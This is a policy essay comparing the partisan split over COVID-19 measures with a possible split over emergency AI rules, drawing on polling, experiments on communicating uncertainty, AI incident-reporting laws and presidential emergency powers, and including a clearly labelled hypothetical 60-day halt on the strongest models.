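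The incidents don't seem to have turned the public against AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and early October. Most Americans felt no effect from the break-ins, and no one ordered them to change anything. The incidents are therefore evidence of how politicians react to bad news about AI, but they don't show how voters would react to emergency rules.

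The technology outages of November 2026 came closer to a public emergency. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights nationwide. Many people suspected AI, but the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. AI was indirectly involved, because organizations were rushing to fix software flaws it had found, and officials blamed the NSA outage on such a fix. No pollster appears to have published figures on whom each party blamed.

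### How an AI crisis would differ from the pandemic

Emergency rules for AI could affect far fewer people than lockdowns did, which should slow a split between the parties. Lockdowns closed schools and restaurants, whereas a pause in training new models would directly affect a few companies. But more than a billion people use AI, and an order to switch off models already in use would interrupt many people's work within hours.

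People also wouldn't be able to tell a stranger's view of AI rules by looking, as they could with masks. This should slow a split too, but probably not by much, because in June 2020 the partisan gap was wider on social distancing than on masks. People could also find other ways to show their side, such as refusing to use AI at all.

Public opinion has little time to divide during an emergency that lasts only hours or days. If payments fail on Tuesday and work again on Thursday, support for the government's response may still be high on Thursday. But emergency rules can last much longer than the emergency, so the parties could still divide over when to end them.

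Factions within the parties should slow a split as well. A Republican voter might hear Trump attack a rule and Hawley defend it. Neither party has a settled reputation on AI for its supporters to rely on. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. AP-NORC's poll two weeks later had Democrats ahead by 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party.

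The parties would probably split faster because no AI agency has the trust that the CDC had in April 2020. After an AI disaster, people would hear mostly from politicians and the companies, and 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These leaders may also persuade one side more than the other. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. However, people in those tests supported specific rules whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

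In an AI crisis, experts would disagree from the first day. AI researchers already argue in public about how dangerous the technology is, so each party could quote credentialed experts at once. The Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter by three scientists opposing lockdowns, came seven months into the pandemic.

Industry money could speed a split because political groups funded by AI companies and their executives already exist and could buy advertising within days. But the money does not all support one policy or one party. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wants mandatory national safety requirements, and some AI groups support candidates of both parties. The spending would divide voters by party mainly if the groups on each side attacked politicians of only one party.

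Rivalry with China could raise or lower support for a strong response, depending on who caused the crisis. If investigators traced an attack to China, Republicans would probably support a strong response, just as Tucker Carlson's viewers took the virus seriously when he presented it as a Chinese threat. If an American company's model was responsible, competition with China would become an argument against restrictions. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said at the September hearing. So far this argument crosses party lines. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared Ernst's concern, while another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

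Disputes over the cause would probably make a split more likely. Australia did not learn of the June breach until September, and early guesses about the November outages were mostly wrong. Until the facts are known, each party can blame whomever it already dislikes, whether a company, a foreign government or the administration. Such disputes can last for years, as the one over the origin of COVID-19 has.

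AI-made propaganda could also speed a split, since anyone could quickly produce convincing video of events that never happened. How much difference this would make is unclear, because the parties divided over COVID-19 without it. Many people would also ask a chatbot what had happened, and the answer would come from a company with a stake in the dispute. The parties have fought over chatbot answers before. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) describes "guardrails" that companies added to stop chatbots from repeating falsehoods, including about COVID-19 vaccines. A company that corrected false claims about its own accident would face much stronger suspicion.

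### A hypothetical 60-day halt

This case is hypothetical, and its percentages are invented. An AI agent running on an American company's model gets into the systems of several payment processors, and most card payments in the United States fail for two days. Nobody knows at first whether a person directed it. The president, a Republican, orders a 60-day halt to the use of the strongest models. In the first week, 80% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans support the halt.

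These starting figures are high but plausible. Even without such a disaster, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

The later figures come from the same calculation as the earlier example of Zaller's model.

In the united-cues scenario, the president and the leaders of both parties defend the halt, and most criticism comes from businesses. By week 4, the criticism has reached 60% of supporters, and 10% of those reached accept it, regardless of party. Between weeks 4 and 12, the costs grow, the criticism reaches 80% of supporters, and 20% of those reached accept it.

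In the divided-cues scenario, the president turns against his own order in the second week and says it helps China, while Democratic leaders defend it. His message reaches 80% of supporters by week 4 and 90% between weeks 4 and 12. Each time, 30% of the Republicans and 5% of the Democrats who hear the message accept it.

| Support for the halt (invented) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
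|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Week 4, united cues | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| Week 4, divided cues | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Week 12, united cues | 63% | 55% | 8 points |
| Week 12, divided cues | 73% | 39% | 34 points |

In week 1 most people want their payment cards to work and the danger to stop, and few have heard any criticism of the order. By week 4 payments are normal again, but companies that relied on the strongest models are still using weaker ones. With united cues, people in both parties become impatient at about the same rate. With divided cues, Republicans who supported the halt begin to see it as a Democratic cause, and Republican support falls by 17 points from 70%. Republican support for stay-at-home orders started at the same level and fell further, by 25 points in four weeks.

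The 60 days run out in week 9, so by week 12 the question is whether to extend the halt. With united cues, small majorities of both parties still favor it, and the leaders can end or replace it without much risk. With divided cues, most Democrats want to extend it and most Republicans want it to end. But if the parties are equal in size, overall support is almost the same with united cues (59%) as with divided cues (56%), so a poll that reported only the national figure would hardly show the split.

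Other Republicans could change this outcome. Suppose Hawley and several governors keep defending the halt, and only 15% of the Republicans who hear the president's message accept it. Republican support is then 62% in week 4 and 53% in week 12, and the partisan gap reaches 20 points instead of 34. The parties would still be seriously divided, but a majority in each would want to keep the halt.

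## Lessons for an AI emergency response

Writing about the pandemic contains at least six pieces of advice that officials could use when announcing a measure like the hypothetical 60-day halt. Experiments support some of them, while others rest on a few episodes from 2020. Nobody has tested any of them in an AI emergency.

| Advice | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is uncertain | Randomized experiments in several countries | Good, if officials can give a range |
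| Never give false reasons to manage behavior | One small experiment on a related question, and episodes from 2020 | Fair |
| Publish end dates and exit conditions | Surveys during Italy's first lockdown | Fair for end dates, weak for exit conditions |
| Compel as few people as possible | Conflicting studies of vaccine mandates | Weak |
| Announce measures through experts and both parties together | An experiment in seven countries | Good, but the effect is small |
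| Keep expert bodies out of unrelated politics | One experiment on a journal's endorsement | Fair |

### Being open about uncertainty

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested how more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish, responded to either a vague or a specific description of a vaccine. A vague description might call the side effects "acceptable," while a specific one might say that the vaccine was less safe than a flu vaccine. Specific bad news made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

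In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Michael Bang Petersen calls the hesitancy that candor causes "reason-based." Officials can answer a worry about a known side effect more easily than a suspicion that they are hiding something. Petersen also expects the trust gained through candor to help in the next health crisis, though the experiments did not test that.

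An AI warning would involve the same trade-off. Suppose officials order a halt and admit that the danger is uncertain and the cost high. Fewer people may support the halt, but more may believe the next warning. Candor is then worth its price if

support lost now × harm at stake now < chance of another emergency × support gained then × harm at stake then

If candor lowers support by 5 points now and raises it by 10 points in the next emergency (invented figures), and both emergencies are equally serious, candor is worthwhile whenever another emergency is more likely than not. After the run of AI incidents in 2026, that seems a reasonable assumption. Candor may also do less harm than it did with vaccines, because a halt depends on compliance from a few companies instead of millions of people. But someone who thinks the first AI disaster could be irreversible will care much more about support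 now, since there might be no second warning.

Officials can admit uncertainty with less loss of trust if they give a numerical range. Early in the pandemic, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Adding a range of 10% to 34% may have made the figure seem slightly less trustworthy, but it did not affect trust in the people who produced it. Saying only that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower could reduce trust in both.

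Giving a range instead of a single number can also soften the effect of later bad news. In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of how effective or how safe a hypothetical vaccine was, with or without a range. At first, the range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. Participants then learned that the real figure was at the bad end of the range. When the figure was about effectiveness, people who had seen the range were now more willing to take the vaccine than people who had seen a single number. The difference was similar for safety, but it could be due to chance.

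*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller British experiment in which 328 adults read a government announcement that a vaccine was either 60% effective or between 50% and 70% effective. Everyone then read that the true figure was nearer 40%. The two groups had trusted the official equally at first, but trust fell further among those given the single figure, even though the range was also wrong. The single-figure announcement also promised an end to restrictions more firmly, so the range may not explain all of the difference.

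These results may not carry over to AI. Officials would often lack the data to calculate a range. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite research showing that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and AI experts disagree a great deal. The British participants were also judging vaccines that every mainstream party in their country supported.

Officials can express too much doubt as well as too little. In 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, although a large body of research had found no link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment with 2,989 American adults in which the new text lowered trust in the CDC and willingness to get vaccinated, with similar effects across parties. One of the researchers said in University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine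 scepticism* (2026) that officials should express doubt in proportion to the evidence. An agency would make the same mistake if it announced that it "could not rule out" AI as the cause of an outage when nothing pointed to AI.

Candor doesn't guarantee trust either. In 2020 German politicians repeatedly stressed how little they knew, while Swedish officials presented their advice as based on evidence. *National health governance, science and the media* shows that confidence in the government's response fell more than twice as much in Germany as in Sweden between the first and second waves, though only half as much as in the United Kingdom. The three countries had such different epidemics that this comparison can't establish how candor affects trust. According to *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications*, most Germans said they preferred openness about uncertainty,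 and this openness seemed particularly good at motivating people who were skeptical of the restrictions.

### False reasons and broken dates

Giving a false reason is worse than leaving out a doubt, but its effect is harder to measure. Anthony Fauci adjusted his public estimates of herd immunity partly to suit polls, and later called them "guestimates," according to KTVU's *Fauci claims herd immunity numbers were 'guestimates,' settles on 75-80%*. No study has isolated how much this reduced trust. In a survey of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, reported in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. This is weak evidence, because people who already distrusted vaccines may have blamed that communication afterward.

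Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025) reports that at Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee's Harvard book talk, an audience member objected that the pandemic was like a war, in which governments put national security before honesty. Macedo answered that leaders in the Vietnam War had also hidden the costs and the poor chances of success. The objection is stronger in an AI emergency, because an attacker might be listening. But officials can decline to describe a security flaw, and explain why, without inventing a reason for the emergency order.

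End dates can mislead people too. In March 2020 the White House asked Americans to help slow the spread of the virus for 15 days. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, later wrote that this was "a start, but I knew it would be just that." Econlib, a free-market economics site, quotes the passage as evidence that she had planned a much longer lockdown from the beginning.

*Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) examines how people respond when a lockdown is extended. Italy's national lockdown was supposed to end on April 3, 2020, but the government extended it to April 13 and then to May 3. In three surveys that spring, the researchers asked Italians how long they expected the lockdown to last and how they would react to extensions of different lengths. People were more likely to say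 they would comply less if an extension was longer than they had expected. Extensions shorter than expected had the opposite but weaker effect.

The surveys measured only intentions. Phone data show that Italians did start to mix more after the second lockdown extension, but the weather was improving and cases were falling, so the missed end dates may not have been the cause.

A published date therefore helps only if officials expect to keep it. For the hypothetical halt, they could say that it will last 30 to 90 days and end once investigators know how the agent got in and have tested a fix. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested whether stating such conditions keeps support higher. A leader can also ignore such conditions, as Trump did when he posted his "LIBERATE" messages the day after his White House published its conditions for reopening.

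### Compulsion and messengers

The advice to compel as few people as possible has the weakest support, because there is little firm evidence that vaccine mandates caused a lasting backlash. But the mandates angered many vaccinated people, and an order that binds only a few AI companies would avoid most of that kind of anger.

Penalties can also discourage people from reporting problems. *Engagement and adherence trade-offs for SARS-CoV-2 contact tracing* used a model to show that outbreaks would become harder to control if penalties for not isolating made fewer people report their infections. The model assumed that penalties would reduce reporting. The UK government still introduced fines in September 2020. An AI company that expects punishment for every incident it reports might also stay quiet. A law could reduce this risk by punishing companies more for hiding an incident than for having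 one.

Flores and colleagues' experiment supports announcing measures through experts or both parties, because neither side rated plans lower when they came from those sources. Getting rival leaders to appear together is difficult, and the United States has no equivalent of Australia's national cabinet.

*Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust in the journal. AI experts may face a similar problem, since many of the best informed work for companies with political ties. A government body whose staff have no such ties would probably be more credible to both parties.

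### Incident reporting and emergency powers

Written advice may not be enough to make leaders frank in an emergency, and a legal requirement would be harder to ignore. Macedo told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that plans drawn up before COVID-19 had urged leaders to be frank that the evidence for public health measures was weak and that the costs were certain. Officials did not follow that advice in 2020.

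People who want to keep AI safety from becoming partisan have proposed several ways to give both parties the same facts before a crisis:

- **A confidential incident database.** AI companies would report their own failures, as pilots do through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs that system and removes names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty.
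- **Bipartisan briefings.** Members of Congress from both parties would hear the same evidence every year.
- **Expert forums.** Researchers, companies and sometimes ordinary citizens would work out standards before the parties take sides.

The pandemic suggests that shared facts would help only a little. Critical care physicians had access to the same drug trials but still divided along ideological lines. Keeping the database confidential is also risky, because it would look like a cover-up if the public learned after a disaster that companies and officials had known of earlier warnings. Publishing regular summaries without company names would reduce that risk.

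Some reporting rules already exist. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier AI to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to alert authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. But a loss of control counts under the law only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. A New York law with a 72-hour deadline is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. The bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would add a federal requirement.

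The president's emergency powers fit an AI crisis poorly. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required companies to report on their training of very powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a president could use the act this way again as long as Congress keeps renewing it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions that involve foreign interests, so it suits an attack from abroad better than an American company's mistake. Under the Communications Act, a president can close communications networks during a war or the threat of one, but that would disrupt far more than AI.

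None of these laws clearly lets a president order an American company to stop training or running a model. The Supreme Court blocked the vaccine rule for large employers because Congress had not clearly authorized it, and the Court could block an AI halt for the same reason. Congress could settle the question in advance with a narrow law that defines what triggers a halt, which companies it covers and how long it lasts. Extending the halt would have to require a vote by Congress, because under the National Emergencies Act an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since.

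### Whether to avoid party conflict or use it

People who work on AI risk disagree about how to get such laws passed. One side wants to keep AI safety out of party conflict, because a party that opposed it on principle could block it for years. Some on this side blame Biden's 2023 order for turning Republicans against AI rules, and advise supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties. Others expect AI to become partisan by about 2028 whatever advocates do, because more voters will care about it. They would push to get bills passed quietly before then, since Congress compromises more easily when few people are watching.

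*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that partisan pressure helps when a position is popular. In its main examples, Trump retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis after intense partisan criticism, because both policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many people on the right insulted him but agreed. The post argues that Trump may be the only person who can bring about a freeze on frontier AI, but that only a dramatic rise in public attention is likely to move him, because he would fear the freeze's effect on the stock market. It also favors funding right-wing groups that worry about AI.

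One COVID-19 case partly supports this argument. Trump briefly endorsed masks in July 2020, when most Americans already wore them. But other leading Republicans had endorsed them first, so he was also under pressure from his own party.

Stay-at-home orders are a worse precedent because their early popularity did not protect them. Most Republicans favored them in April 2020 and Democratic leaders defended them, but Republican support fell quickly as Trump pushed to reopen. The tariff example is also less encouraging because market pressure would probably work against an AI halt if Trump were considering one, whereas falling markets helped push him to suspend many tariffs in April 2025.

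An AI law passed with little public debate could be weakened once someone uses it. State health officials had held broad emergency powers for decades without much public argument, but after the pandemic drew attention to those powers, many states permanently weakened them. Operation Warp Speed is a more hopeful precedent. It worked through contracts with companies, so it could produce vaccines while the public was still divided over taking them. AI incident reporting would also depend more on companies than on the public.

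After the midterms, AI in general gets too much attention for Congress to legislate on it quietly, though a technical bill on incident reporting might still pass without much notice. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but a bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Pressure from Democrats alone is therefore unlikely to get a bill enacted. Republicans such as Josh Hawley are better placed to apply that pressure, because Republican voters can agree with them without siding with the other party.
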